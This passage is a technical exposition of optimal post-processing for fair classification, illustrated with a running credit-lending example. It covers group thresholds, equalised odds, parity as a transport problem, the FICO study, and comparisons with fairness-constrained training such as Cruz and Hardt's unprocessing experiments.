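The loss at each corner changes gradually with the data, and so does the lowest of these losses, but which corner has the lowest loss can change abruptly. If only the losses assigned to errors change, the set of allowed rules stays the same, and no allowed rule's loss changes by more than δ, then the lowest loss also changes by at most δ. The old optimum may no longer be the best rule, but its loss exceeds the new minimum by at most 2δ.

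Changes in the groups' rates also alter which operating points are reachable. Hardt and colleagues bound the loss from using a slightly wrong score under equalised odds, and their geometric argument also works for labels. Suppose no group's true or false positive rate changes by more than d, and the classifier stays informative. Then for every useful operating point that all groups could reach before, there is one they can all reach now whose true and false positive rates each differ from the old ones by at most d. In the running example, the lowest cost can therefore rise by at most d(1,100c + 900). For the three corrected records, d is 0.005 and c is 2, so the limit is 15.5. The actual rise was 10.

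Pichler and colleagues prove a similar result for any happiness function, as long as there is some tolerance to spare. When every estimated coefficient is within δ of the truth, their lemma bounds the true minimum loss at tolerance ε by the estimated minimum at tolerance ε − 2δ, plus δ. These margins are too small, because errors in different cells can add up. For example, if the estimated population shares are 0.005 too high in each of the classifier's four correct cells and 0.005 too low in each of its four wrong cells, the estimated error rate is 0.02 too low. With two labels and two groups, both margins should be 4δ. The lemma's conclusion that small errors in the coefficients have a small effect on the loss still holds.

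Without any tolerance, even the loss can be unstable if the rule doesn't have access to group membership. Suppose the base classifier approves 40% of each group. Leaving the labels alone satisfies parity. If the rates in the data are instead 40% and 41%, exact parity requires such a rule to treat both predicted labels the same, so its output carries no information about the prediction. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the labels could stay as they are. Xian and Zhao's general bound also weakens as the tolerance shrinks. For small tolerances ε, the bound on the possible extra loss from an error e in the information about groups is proportional to e/(ε + e). An error of 0.01 gives a factor of about 0.09 at a tolerance of 0.1, a factor of 0.5 at a tolerance of 0.01, and no useful guarantee at zero.

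A deployer who re-solves the programme with each new batch of records should therefore compare the old and new rules before switching. After the three corrections, the lender could have kept group B's labels and adjusted group A's probabilities by less than one percentage point each. This would have raised the objective from 900 to 901 and kept about 670 loans. The churn limit that Chzhen and colleagues describe can limit such changes automatically, if it measures them against the rule already in use.

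Under accuracy equality, the running example is exactly at the tie, so even a small change in the relative cost of errors can change the best rule. The best rule approves 300 people in group A if a default costs the lender 1% more than a missed repayer, and 700 if it costs 1% less. The lender's total cost differs between these two rules by about the cost of two missed repayers.

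## Relabelling scores with group thresholds

Most classifiers compute a score before they produce a label. A credit model, for example, estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and predicts 1 if the estimate is above a threshold. The label doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold, so a relabelling rule treats an applicant who narrowly missed it like one who was far below it. A decision maker who has the scores can be more selective about whose labels to change.

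Suppose the base classifier in the running example uses the Bayes-optimal score, which is the true probability of repayment given everything observed about a person. The score takes four values in each group, and the classifier predicts 1 for the two highest.

| Band | A: score | A: repay / default | A: operating point | B: score | B: repay / default | B: operating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
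| Top | 0.91 | 100 / 10 | (0.02, 0.2) | 0.73 | 80 / 30 | (0.05, 0.2) |
| Upper | 0.77 | 300 / 90 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.57 | 120 / 90 | (0.2, 0.5) |
| Lower | 0.29 | 50 / 120 | (0.44, 0.9) | 0.40 | 120 / 180 | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Bottom | 0.15 | 50 / 280 | (1, 1) | 0.21 | 80 / 300 | (1, 1) |

Each row shows the operating point that results from approving that band and every band above it. Joining these points, starting from (0, 0), gives the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Scores therefore give each group a whole curve of operating points instead of the one informative point it had with labels alone. Randomising between thresholds also makes every point between the curve and the diagonal reachable.

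A score with finitely many values is just a classifier with more labels, so the linear programme works as before, with one row per band. It gives these results:

| Criterion | Errors using labels | Errors using scores | Best rule using scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 520 | No changes |
| Statistical parity | 594 | 556 | Approve 60% of B's lower band |
| Equal opportunity | 632.5 | 580 | Approve all of B's lower band |
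| Accuracy equality | 640 | 640 | Lower A's accuracy to 0.68 |
| Equalised odds | 670 | 670 | Move A to B's operating point |

Parity still requires 180 more approvals in group B, but they now all come from the lower band, where 40% of people repay, compared with 29% of all B's predicted negatives. Under equal opportunity, the best rule using labels took loans away from 150 repayers in group A. With scores, the best rule leaves group A's decisions unchanged and instead approves 300 more people in group B, of whom 120 repay and 180 default.

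Using scores does not reduce the number of errors under equalised odds here, because group B's original operating point is still the best common one. Scores do help when defaults are weighted more heavily. If a default is 2.5 times as bad as rejecting someone who would repay, the best rule using labels rejects all 2,000 applicants, for a loss of 900. With scores, both groups can move to (0.05, 0.2), which approves 180 repayers and 55 defaulters and reduces the loss to 857.5. Rejecting everyone becomes optimal with scores only when a default is about 3.3 times as bad.

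### Equalised odds with two thresholds per group

Hardt and colleagues point out that giving each group its own threshold achieves equalised odds only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and that the curves may meet only at the ends, where the rule approves everyone or no one. In the running example, group B's curve is below group A's everywhere between those ends.

Randomising solves this problem because it lets each group reach any point under its own curve. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can reach is therefore the one on the lowest curve. Improving the score for a group whose curve is already higher does not raise this limit.

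The rule reaches a point under a group's curve by mixing two thresholds. It approves everyone above the higher threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. In the running example, group A has to reach (0.2, 0.5). The rule can do this by approving the top band, rejecting the bottom band and approving each of the 560 people in the two middle bands with probability 3/7. On average, it then approves 150 repayers and 90 defaulters from the middle bands, in addition to the 100 repayers and 10 defaulters in the top band. This gives the required approval rates of 250/500 among repayers and 100/500 among defaulters. Only the 560 decisions in the middle bands are randomised, whereas the rule using labels had to randomise all 1,000.

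Two thresholds are always enough when the curve has no gaps. A score with only a few values may need a third.

Different mixtures can reach the same operating point. Group A can also reach (0.2, 0.5) by approving the top and upper bands with probability 0.58 and the lower band with probability 0.35. This rule makes the same 350 errors in group A, but it guarantees nobody a loan, not even people with a 91% chance of repaying. Most lenders would prefer the first rule, although the loss and the fairness criterion don't distinguish between the two.

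If the groups' ROC curves coincide, no coin flips are needed. One threshold per group is enough, though the thresholds may differ. In an example from Hardt and colleagues, adding a constant to one group's scores moves its threshold but leaves its ROC curve unchanged.

### Equal opportunity without coin flips

Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. If each group's curve is continuous, it passes through every true positive rate between 0 and 1, so every group has a threshold that gives the chosen rate, even if the curves don't meet. In the running example, both groups happen to have a corner at a true positive rate of 0.8, so the best rule needs no coin flips even though the scores take only four values.

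Hardt and colleagues conclude that the optimal solution is one deterministic threshold per group. This also requires the curves to have no dents. A dent appears when the score ranks some people in the wrong order. Choosing randomly between a threshold on each side of the dent then gives the same true positive rate with fewer false positives than any single threshold, so the best rule may need to be random. The Bayes-optimal score's curves have no dents, because each step down the ranking adds people who are less likely to repay.

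The thresholds are easy to find because the lowest cost is a convex function of the true positive rate that the groups share. Hardt and colleagues use ternary search, which compares the cost at two trial rates, discards the part of the range beyond the one with the higher cost, and repeats.

### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on American credit scores, using data from a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850. They used four racial groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. A person counted as a defaulter if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the next 18 to 24 months.

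Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for prime-rate loans. In these data, 82% of people at that score don't default, so the study assumes a lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 82%. For such a lender, a loan to a defaulter is 82/18, or about 4.6, times as costly as a missed repayer. The study compares the most profitable rule under five policies:

| Policy | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
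|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; each group has its own threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Equal rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what parity costs. Equalised odds costs 19.8%, because the lender can't use the score's better accuracy for white applicants and has to classify every group as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. Lending also becomes more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

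The race-blind policy gives up little profit, but black non-defaulters are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones under both this policy and the maximum-profit one. Under parity, black non-defaulters are more likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

One threshold per group can't achieve equalised odds in these data, so the rule uses two thresholds for each group and approves applicants who score between them with a fixed probability. As in the running example, the range of scores over which it randomises isn't uniquely defined. Hardt and colleagues chose the range that contains the fewest people. This is a sensible way to break the tie because it minimises the number of applicants whose loan depends on chance, but maximising profit doesn't require it.

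The study counts a default on any account, so its percentages do not predict what a real lender would lose. At a score of 620, the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan is only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader definition because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds more clearly. The ranking of the criteria also depends on the data. In the running example, parity gives the fewest errors, with 556 compared with 580 for equal opportunity and 670 for equalised odds.

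### Why the score and the group are enough

Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is Bayes-optimal, a fair classifier with access to a person's whole file can't do better than the best fair rule that uses only the score and the group.

Their proof covers every criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of the true label, the group and the final label, which they call an oblivious criterion. Parity, equalised odds, accuracy equality and equal precision all qualify. Take any classifier f that satisfies the criterion, however it uses the file. Now replace it as follows:

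1. For an applicant with score r in group g, pick at random another person with the same score and group.
2. Apply f to that other person's file.
3. Give the applicant the resulting label.

The new rule uses only the applicant's score and group. It approves people with a given score and group at the same rate as f did. Everyone with score r has the same probability r of repaying, so approving different people with that score doesn't change the expected number of repayers approved. The joint distribution of true label, group and final label is therefore unchanged, and so are the loss and every oblivious measure of fairness.

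Suppose a classifier approves 180 of the 300 people in group B's lower band because they own a car. If the score takes everything observed into account, car owners in this band repay 40% of the time, like everyone else in it. Approving each of the 300 people with probability 0.6 therefore gives the same expected results.

The argument works only if the true label has two possible values, because a single number then describes the label's whole distribution. With more than two values, the score has to be a list of probabilities, one for each value.

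The proposition is stated as if an optimal fair classifier always existed, but the proof doesn't establish that. It replaces each fair classifier with one that has the same loss and uses only the score and the group, so if the losses of fair classifiers approach a minimum without reaching it, the losses of their replacements do too. As before, this can happen under a strict limit such as "the selection rates differ by less than 0.05", which is also an oblivious criterion. The score and the group are therefore sufficient for every oblivious criterion, but to guarantee that a best rule exists, the constraints must also be closed.

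### When the score is only close to optimal

Nobody has the exact Bayes-optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues bound the extra loss from using an approximate one. Among people with the same group and true label, the share scoring above a given threshold may differ between the approximate and optimal scores. Let d be the largest such difference over all groups, labels and thresholds. With a suitably bounded loss, the best equalised-odds rule from the approximate score has an expected loss at most 2√2·d above that of the best equalised-odds rule from any classifier. The same bound holds for equal opportunity.

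If d is 0.01, this allows about 57 extra errors among 2,000 people. For plain error counts, the tighter bound that held for labels also holds for scores. Raising the false positive rate by d and lowering the true positive rate by d from the best common operating point under the optimal score gives a new point. Each group's approximate curve passes on or above this point, because the curve shifts by at most d in each direction and never falls as the false positive rate rises. All groups can therefore reach the new point or, if it is below the diagonal, the point where the line from the old point to the new one crosses the diagonal. Both rates get worse by at most d, so the error rate rises by at most d, which is at most 20 extra errors among 2,000 people when d is 0.01.

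The condition on d is weak in that the two scores may disagree about individuals as long as their distributions are similar. But it can also be needlessly strict. For example, squaring every score makes d large but keeps everyone in the same order, so the curves don't change and no accuracy is lost.

A small d also doesn't guarantee a good classifier, because the comparison is with the best fair rule, which may itself be poor if the available features predict little. This comparison doesn't establish whether the method does better than training a fair model from the start. Hardt and colleagues recommend getting better features and more data first, and using their method only when that is no longer an option.

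### Existence when there are infinitely many scores

The existence proof for finitely many labels relied on a sequence of rules having a convergent subsequence. With infinitely many possible scores or files, that step needs a different notion of convergence.

Let h(x, g) be the probability that a randomised rule approves a person with features x in group g. Suppose people are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and rule n cuts the line into 2n equal slices and approves every other slice. As n grows, the share of people approved in any fixed stretch of the line approaches one half. Measured by such averages, the rules converge to h = 1/2, a fair coin toss for everyone. They don't converge person by person, because the decision for a given person can keep flipping.

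The Banach–Alaoglu theorem from functional analysis implies that, on ordinary feature spaces, every sequence of randomised rules has a subsequence whose averages converge to those of another randomised rule. The proof needs this kind of convergence because the loss, the selection rate, the true and false positive rates and the accuracy are all such averages. The limiting rule therefore satisfies the same fairness equations, and the rest of the finite proof carries over, even at zero tolerance, as long as some fair rule exists.

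In their proof, Zhang and colleagues instead use the theorem's positive tolerance to keep the Lagrange multipliers bounded, which their formula for the optimal rule requires.

The argument fails for deterministic rules, since the limit of the slicing rules is a coin toss. The same problem arises in optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Divol and Gaucher (2024) note in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* that an optimal transport plan, which may split the mass at a point between several destinations, always exists, but an optimal map, which sends each point to a single destination, may not.

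### Ties at the threshold

In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) find the thresholds using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result that describes the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. They adapt it to describe the most accurate classifier with a given gap between groups. This is the same kind of problem because accuracy and the gap are both linear in the approval probabilities. The rule must also specify how to treat people whose scores are exactly at the threshold.

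For parity between two groups of equal size, the lemma gives a threshold of ½ + t in one group and ½ − t in the other. As t rises, the gap between the selection rates never grows and the number of errors never falls. The best rule therefore uses the smallest t that closes the gap, and a one-dimensional search can find it.

The running example shows why ties matter. With t = 0, both thresholds are 0.5 and group A's selection rate is 0.18 higher than B's. No decisions change until t reaches 0.1, where the thresholds are 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. Everyone in B's lower band has a score of exactly 0.4. Rejecting the whole band leaves the gap at 0.18, while approving it raises B's selection rate to 0.62, which is 0.12 higher than A's. Exact parity requires approving 60% of the band, and since its members all have the same score, the rule has to choose among them at random.

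Zeng and colleagues avoid ties in their main theorem by assuming that the scores have a probability density, so that almost nobody is exactly at the threshold. They note that without this assumption, the optimal classifier has to randomise carefully at the threshold.

They also state that for equalised odds, at any positive tolerance, some optimal rule has one deterministic threshold per group. This can't be true in general, because one threshold per group is a severe restriction when the tolerance is small and the curves are far apart. Suppose the scores within each band of the running example differ slightly, so that a threshold can split any band. At a tolerance of 0.05, the best rule with one threshold per group makes about 664 errors, while the best randomised rule makes 620.

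Xian and Zhao break ties by adding a little random noise from a continuous distribution to the scores, so exact ties almost never occur. In B's lower band, the solver would place the threshold so that the noise lifts 60% of the band above it. The noise works like a coin toss because it is drawn afresh for every decision, but the same formula now applies to everyone. In their experiments, the noise's range was about one ten-thousandth of a typical score. The added error is at most half the noise's maximum size for each label, which is negligible here.

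Tree-based models often give many people the same score, so ties are common. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, also add noise when predicting numbers instead of labels, but omit it when the model's outputs are already continuous.

Equalised odds causes ties even when every score is different. In the running example, the fairness multipliers cancel both the gain from approving a repayer in group A and the loss from approving a defaulter in that group, so approving and rejecting are equally good for everyone in the group, whatever their score. In Xian and Zhao's formula, the noise grows relative to the score in the group whose outcomes the score predicts better. This lowers that group's curve until it meets the other group's.

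### The optimal rule for several labels

Xian and Zhao extend thresholds to any number of labels in a method called LinearPost. A person with features x gets the label y that minimises

r(x, y) + Σₖ g(x, k) · w(y, k).

Here r(x, y) is the expected loss from giving the person label y. When the loss counts errors, r(x, y) is the probability that y is wrong. The second term corrects for fairness. In it, g(x, k) is the probability that the person belongs to category k, and w(y, k) is the weight for giving label y to people in that category.

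The categories depend on the criterion. For parity they are simply the groups. If the rule knows each person's group, the correction is a fixed amount for each label and group. For equalised odds, each category combines a group with a true label. Nobody knows the true label at the time of the decision, so g(x, k) is the person's estimated probability of having it, which a good score already provides. (LinearPost also works when the group is unknown, if a second model predicts it.)

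The weights come from the dual of the linear programme. For each fairness constraint on a label y, the dual assigns a multiplier to every category involved, and these multipliers sum to zero. The weight w(y, k) is minus the sum of the multipliers for label y and category k, divided by the category's share of the population.

Under parity in the running example, one valid set of weights is:

| | Approve | Reject |
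|---|---|---|
| Group A | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Group B | −0.1 | +0.1 |

In A's upper band, approving has a loss of 0.23 + 0.1 = 0.33 and rejecting has a loss of 0.77 − 0.1 = 0.67, so the rule approves. In B's lower band, approving has a loss of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and rejecting has a loss of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the same tie as before. With two labels, the weights reproduce the thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

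The weights can't break ties, so the theorem assumes that each person almost always has a single best label. The random noise ensures this. A decision maker who wants a deterministic rule can leave out the noise and accept some gap between the groups.

Zhang and colleagues don't need this assumption, because their rule may randomise among tied labels. Their practical version includes an entropy reward with weight τ, which adds at most τ·log m to the loss for m labels. A smaller τ brings the rule closer to the optimum but magnifies the effect of estimation errors, because part of their error bound grows like 1/τ. The method therefore works best with a small but positive τ. They compared their method with LinearPost and two other post-processing methods on four datasets, three of which had at least four labels, and report competitive or better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

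### Parity as a transport problem

The lowest possible error rate under parity can be described geometrically. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, represent each person by their list of label probabilities. With three labels, each list is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the labels. Giving someone a label means moving their point to that label's corner.

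If a person has probability s of truly having label j, giving them that label is wrong with probability 1 − s. The distance from the person's list of probabilities to corner j, measured by adding up the absolute differences, is 2(1 − s), or twice the probability of error. If a fixed share of a group must get each label, the group's lowest possible error rate is therefore half the smallest average distance its points must move to reach the corners in those shares. This smallest average distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance.

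Parity requires every group to have the same shares q. The lowest error rate is therefore

min over q of Σ_g Pr(G = g) · ½ · W₁(s_g, q),

where s_g is the distribution of points in group g. The best q is a kind of average of the groups' distributions, called a barycentre, with all its mass at the corners. With a tolerance, each group has its own shares, which may differ by up to the tolerance.

In the running example, q is just the common selection rate:

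| Common selection rate | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 297 | 320 | 617 |
| 0.40 | 254 | 336 | 590 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 356 | 556 |
| 0.60 | 241 | 376 | 617 |

The minimum is at 0.50, with the same 556 errors as before. The optimal transport plan also gives the rule. In group B, it sends the top and upper bands and 60% of the lower band to "approve", and everyone else to "reject".

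The formula separates two reasons why parity can reduce accuracy. If the features determined the true label exactly, every point would be at a corner, and only the base rates would matter. In the running example, parity would then cause the same 100 errors as it does for a perfect classifier.

When labels are uncertain, parity can reduce accuracy even if the base rates are equal. Suppose half of one group has a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, while five sixths of another group have a score of 0.6 and the rest 0. Half of each group repays, but the most accurate classifier approves 50% of the first group and 83% of the second. Parity does not reduce accuracy if the groups have the same distribution of scores. Xian and colleagues note that this can also be true when the distributions differ, partly because the most accurate classifier may not be unique.

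The method satisfies the parity constraint however inaccurate the score is, because it directly controls the share of each group that gets each label. An inaccurate score only adds errors, and the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities limits how many.

### Constraints on precision

None of these formulas covers equal precision, which becomes a linear constraint only when the common precision is fixed in advance. Jiang and Dobriban therefore try a grid of values for the common precision. For each value, they solve a linear programme over the regions under the groups' ROC curves, and they keep the best solution. They prove that searching over all values solves the original problem. They can also add limits on parity and equalised odds to the same programme.

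For exactly equal precision in the running example, the search gives:

| Common precision | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 316 | 320 | 636 |
| 0.70 | 251 | 347 | 597 |
| 0.727 | 235 | 350 | 585 |

The best shared precision is 0.727, the precision of B's top band. At any higher value, no rule could approve anyone in group B. The lender reaches 0.727 by approving only B's top band and about 84 people from A's lower band. Using scores, the lender can equalise precision with 585 errors, compared with about 643 using labels alone. But few people would call the result fairer to group B, because it cuts that group's approvals from 320 to 110 and gives loans to people in group A who have a 29% chance of repaying.

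Precision also complicates the existence proof, since it is undefined for a group in which nobody is approved. A sequence of rules with equal precision could approve fewer and fewer people in a group and, in the limit, nobody. The limiting rule would then not satisfy the precision constraint. Jiang and Dobriban prevent this by requiring a small minimum selection rate in every group.

They tested the method on COMPAS data with two groups and on ACSIncome, a census dataset about income, with five. The target was a gap of at most 0.05 in selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and precision, all at once. The table also shows LinearPost with only a parity constraint:

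| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Selection gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no correction | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, parity only | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| COMPAS, all four limits | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ACSIncome, no correction | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| ACSIncome, parity only | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| ACSIncome, all four limits | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Correcting only the selection rates made the precision gap worse on both datasets. The method with all four limits avoided this but lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. Most of that loss seems unavoidable, since a rule fitted to the test data itself did at most one point better.

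The precision gap still averaged 0.07, above the target of 0.05. Jiang and Dobriban count the constraint as met because the target is within two standard deviations of the average. This standard is generous, and on COMPAS the gap was already 0.07 before any correction.

Another experiment on ACSIncome limited the gaps in true positive rate, precision and false omission rate (the share of rejected people who are truly positive) to 0.10 each. Accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the gap in selection rates, which was left unconstrained, doubled from 0.24 to 0.48.

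## How the rule compares with training for fairness

The optimal relabelling rule is the best only among rules that use just the base classifier's output and the group. A developer who goes back to the applicants' files, or trains a new classifier with the fairness criterion built in, has more options and may find a better classifier.

In the running example, retraining would not reduce errors under equalised odds, but it could avoid 38 errors under parity and 52.5 under equal opportunity. Relabelling scores instead of labels would give the same reductions, because no fair classifier can beat the best rule based on the Bayes-optimal score and the group.

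Tang and Zhang prove that, under equalised odds, the best fair classifier using all the features is never worse than one obtained by post-processing. This is because the base classifier is a function of the features, so a relabelled version of it is one of the random functions of features and group that fair training optimises over.

But a real training algorithm may not find the best of these functions. It usually searches a restricted family, such as linear models, which may not contain the randomly relabelled classifier. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) prove that finding a nearly optimal fair linear classifier is intractable in the worst case, assuming that a certain problem about random logical formulas is hard. So fair training is better in principle, but the size of its advantage in practice has to be measured.

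### When relabelling can only guess

Woodworth and colleagues also show how badly relabelling can do. Their example has two groups, one feature with two values, and a parameter ε, set here to 0.1. Half of the people repay. The group matches the true label for 90% of people and the feature matches it for 80%, and among people with the same true label, the feature and the group are independent. For 1,000 people this gives:

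| | Repay | Default | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, feature 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| Group 1, feature 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Group 0, feature 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Group 0, feature 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

Whatever the value of the feature, most people in group 1 repay and most people in group 0 default. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores the feature. It approves everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, making 100 errors.

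The classifier's operating points are (1, 1) in group 1 and (0, 0) in group 0, so both parallelograms collapse to the diagonal. Any relabelling rule that satisfies equalised odds must therefore approve everyone with the same probability, and it makes 500 errors whatever that probability is. Approving exactly the people with feature 1 puts both groups at (0.2, 0.8) and makes 200 errors. No fair classifier makes fewer, because the two groups have the same ROC curve and this is the point on it with the fewest errors.

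The difference grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, the base classifier is wrong 1% of the time and the fair rule 2% of the time, but relabelling is still wrong half the time.

A tolerance doesn't help much. If t is the allowed gap, the best relabelling rule makes 500 − 400t errors, so it matches the fair rule's 200 only when t reaches 0.75. The problem arises under parity as well as equalised odds. Under parity, relabelling again makes 500 errors, while the best classifier that uses the feature makes about 427.

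This example is consistent with the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which assumes access to the Bayes-optimal score rather than only the Bayes-optimal label used here. Applicants with a 97% chance of repaying get the same label as applicants with a 69% chance. With the scores, a threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 would recover the fair rule exactly.

But numerical outputs aren't always enough. Woodworth and colleagues show that training with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, leads to the same failure. The best output under that loss takes only two values here, so it carries no more information than the label.

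The example is extreme, but small changes to the frequencies leave it intact as long as no row of the table crosses 50%. Something close to it can happen whenever positives are rare in one group. If the classifier rejects every member of that group, the group is at (0, 0), and exact equalised odds then forces every other group onto the diagonal too.

### When the model itself is restricted

In another example from the same paper, the model outputs scores and is trained with squared loss. Squared loss normally moves a model's scores towards the true probabilities, but here the developer allows only linear models with a single input. For the 1,000 people above, the best such model uses the group instead of the feature, and gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1.

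Everyone in a group now has the same score, so thresholds can't separate people within a group. The best fair prediction derived from this model is ½ for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.25. A model that used only the feature would be fair and have an error of 0.16. The theorem doesn't apply here because the score is the best in its family but isn't Bayes-optimal.

Woodworth and colleagues give a variant that limits the total size of the weights instead of the number of inputs. With a limit of 0.3, the best model again puts all its weight on the group. A fair model within the same limit has a squared error of 0.1825, compared with 0.25 after correction. (Their printed formula gives 0.2425, because the sign of its last term is wrong.)

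A score fails in this way only if the model ignores the feature completely, whereas a label fails even if the model uses the feature, as long as the feature never changes the decision. Without the restriction, the best linear model is about 0.03 + 0.28 × feature + 0.67 × group, which reproduces all four shares in the table and is therefore Bayes-optimal. Even a tiny positive weight on the feature would prevent the failure, because people in the same group with different features would get different scores, and group thresholds could then separate them.

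Under a weaker criterion, correcting a linear model afterwards costs nothing. Woodworth and colleagues call it equalised correlations, and it requires

cov(R, G) · var(Y) = cov(R, Y) · cov(Y, G),

where R is the score, cov is covariance and var is variance. They prove that the best linear score satisfying this equation can always be computed from the best unconstrained linear score and the group. In the example, the correction cancels the weight on the group and rescales the rest, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 × feature. That is the same fair model as before, and it satisfies full equalised odds as well.

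One recommendation for the general case is to build approximate fairness into training and then relabel the trained classifier's outputs. Part of the justification is that if the larger of a classifier's two error-rate gaps is α, making both gaps zero raises its error rate by at most α. In the running example, α is 0.3 and the error rate rises by 0.075.

The same bound limits how much more accurate fair training could be than relabelling. If the base classifier is the most accurate in its family, no fair classifier in that family is more accurate, so relabelling has an error rate at most α higher than the best fair classifier in the family. Relabelling can therefore be much less accurate than fair training only when the initial gap is large, as in the example with labels, where the gap is 1.

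### Unprocessing, and a test on real data

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur in practice. They argue that two common mistakes distorted the comparisons in many papers that had reported improvements over post-processing.

Fair training usually leaves some gap between groups, whereas researchers usually ran post-processing with exact equality, which reduces accuracy the most. Cruz and Hardt solved the linear programme at each tolerance (the largest gap allowed) so that they could compare methods with the same gap.

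The other concerns the base model. Suppose a fair model trained for the running example makes 640 errors with equal error rates, while relabelling the base model's outputs gives 670. The new model may make fewer errors simply because its scores are better, in which case relabelling those scores might do just as well.

To separate the two explanations, Cruz and Hardt use a procedure they call unprocessing. They take the scores of any trained model, including one trained for fairness, and choose the group thresholds that minimise errors with no fairness constraint. If this brings the hypothetical fair model down to 490 errors, compared with 520 for the base classifier, then the fair model has better scores, and comparing it with the base classifier puts post-processing at a disadvantage. The right comparison applies post-processing to the fair model's own scores.

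Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of method and model. Four were ordinary learners: gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined learners with five fairness methods, two of which change the data and three of which change the training. In each of 11 evaluations, they trained every combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 11,000 models. Five evaluations used American census data with four racial groups, five used the same data with only the two largest groups, and one used a medical survey.

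In each evaluation, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one on validation data. They then computed that model's best group thresholds at tolerances 0.01 apart and compared the results with all 1,000 models as originally trained, using separate test data. In every evaluation and at every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals.

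Unprocessing also helps explain the result. On the census income data, fairness-trained models at first occupied a different region from ordinary ones, being less accurate and more equal. After unprocessing, the two sets overlapped. So fairness training had mostly changed the models' cutoff between approval and rejection, which group thresholds can also do after training. Computing the thresholds is faster too. The linear programme usually took a few seconds, while two of the training methods took ten to a hundred times as long to fit as the base model.

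Fairness methods can still be useful during training. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. On two of these tasks, the model combined gradient boosting with a method that removes correlations between the features and the group. On the third, it combined gradient boosting with a search over weighted training problems. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain some of these gains. They find that a developer should take the most accurate scores available, whatever method produced them, and then adjust the thresholds.

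Some of the 11 evaluations were also easy tests of relabelling. With two groups, the best model's gap before any correction was below 0.1 on four of the five tasks and below 0.01 on two. On those two, by the bound above, relabelling could hardly have been more than one percentage point worse than fair training. The income task with four groups was harder, with a gap of 0.38. The medical survey had only about 49,000 records, and its confidence intervals were so wide that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

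All six datasets are tables with columns such as age and education. Gradient boosting does very well on such data, so its scores are probably close to Bayes-optimal, which is when post-processing should in theory work best. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They assume that the decision maker knows each person's group and may use it.

For relabelling in the strict sense, the biggest limitation is that the study adjusted scores, so it provides no evidence about deployers who receive only hard labels. For them, relabelling could still reduce to guessing, as it does in the example. They should ask the vendor for scores before accepting a large loss of accuracy.

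### How good the score has to be

Nobody can verify that a score is Bayes-optimal, so a weaker condition that still guarantees good results would be useful. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) provides one.

A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive. It is multicalibrated for a collection of subsets if this is also true within each subset. If one of the subsets is women, 70% of the women with a score of 0.7 must be truly positive. The approximate version allows an average error of up to α, weighting each score value by its share of people.

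Suppose a developer could train any classifier in some family H. The theorem requires the score to be multicalibrated for the groups, for the set of people whom each classifier in H would approve, and for the overlap of each such set with each group. (If the groups themselves overlap, the score must satisfy a further condition.) Post-processing this score then gives an error rate at most

5α + 4√α

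above that of the best fair classifier in H, with almost the same fairness gap. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove this for equal false positive rates and describe how to adapt it to other criteria.

The proof compares the post-processed rule with the best fair classifier h in the family:

1. The score is right on average for the people h approves, in every group. It therefore gives accurate estimates of h's error rate and of its false positive rate in each group.
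2. Post-processing finds the rule with the fewest estimated errors among *all* rules that satisfy the estimated constraint. Since h is one of the candidates, the chosen rule has no more estimated errors than h.
3. The score is also right on average for the people whom the chosen rule approves, so that rule's real error rate is close to the estimate.

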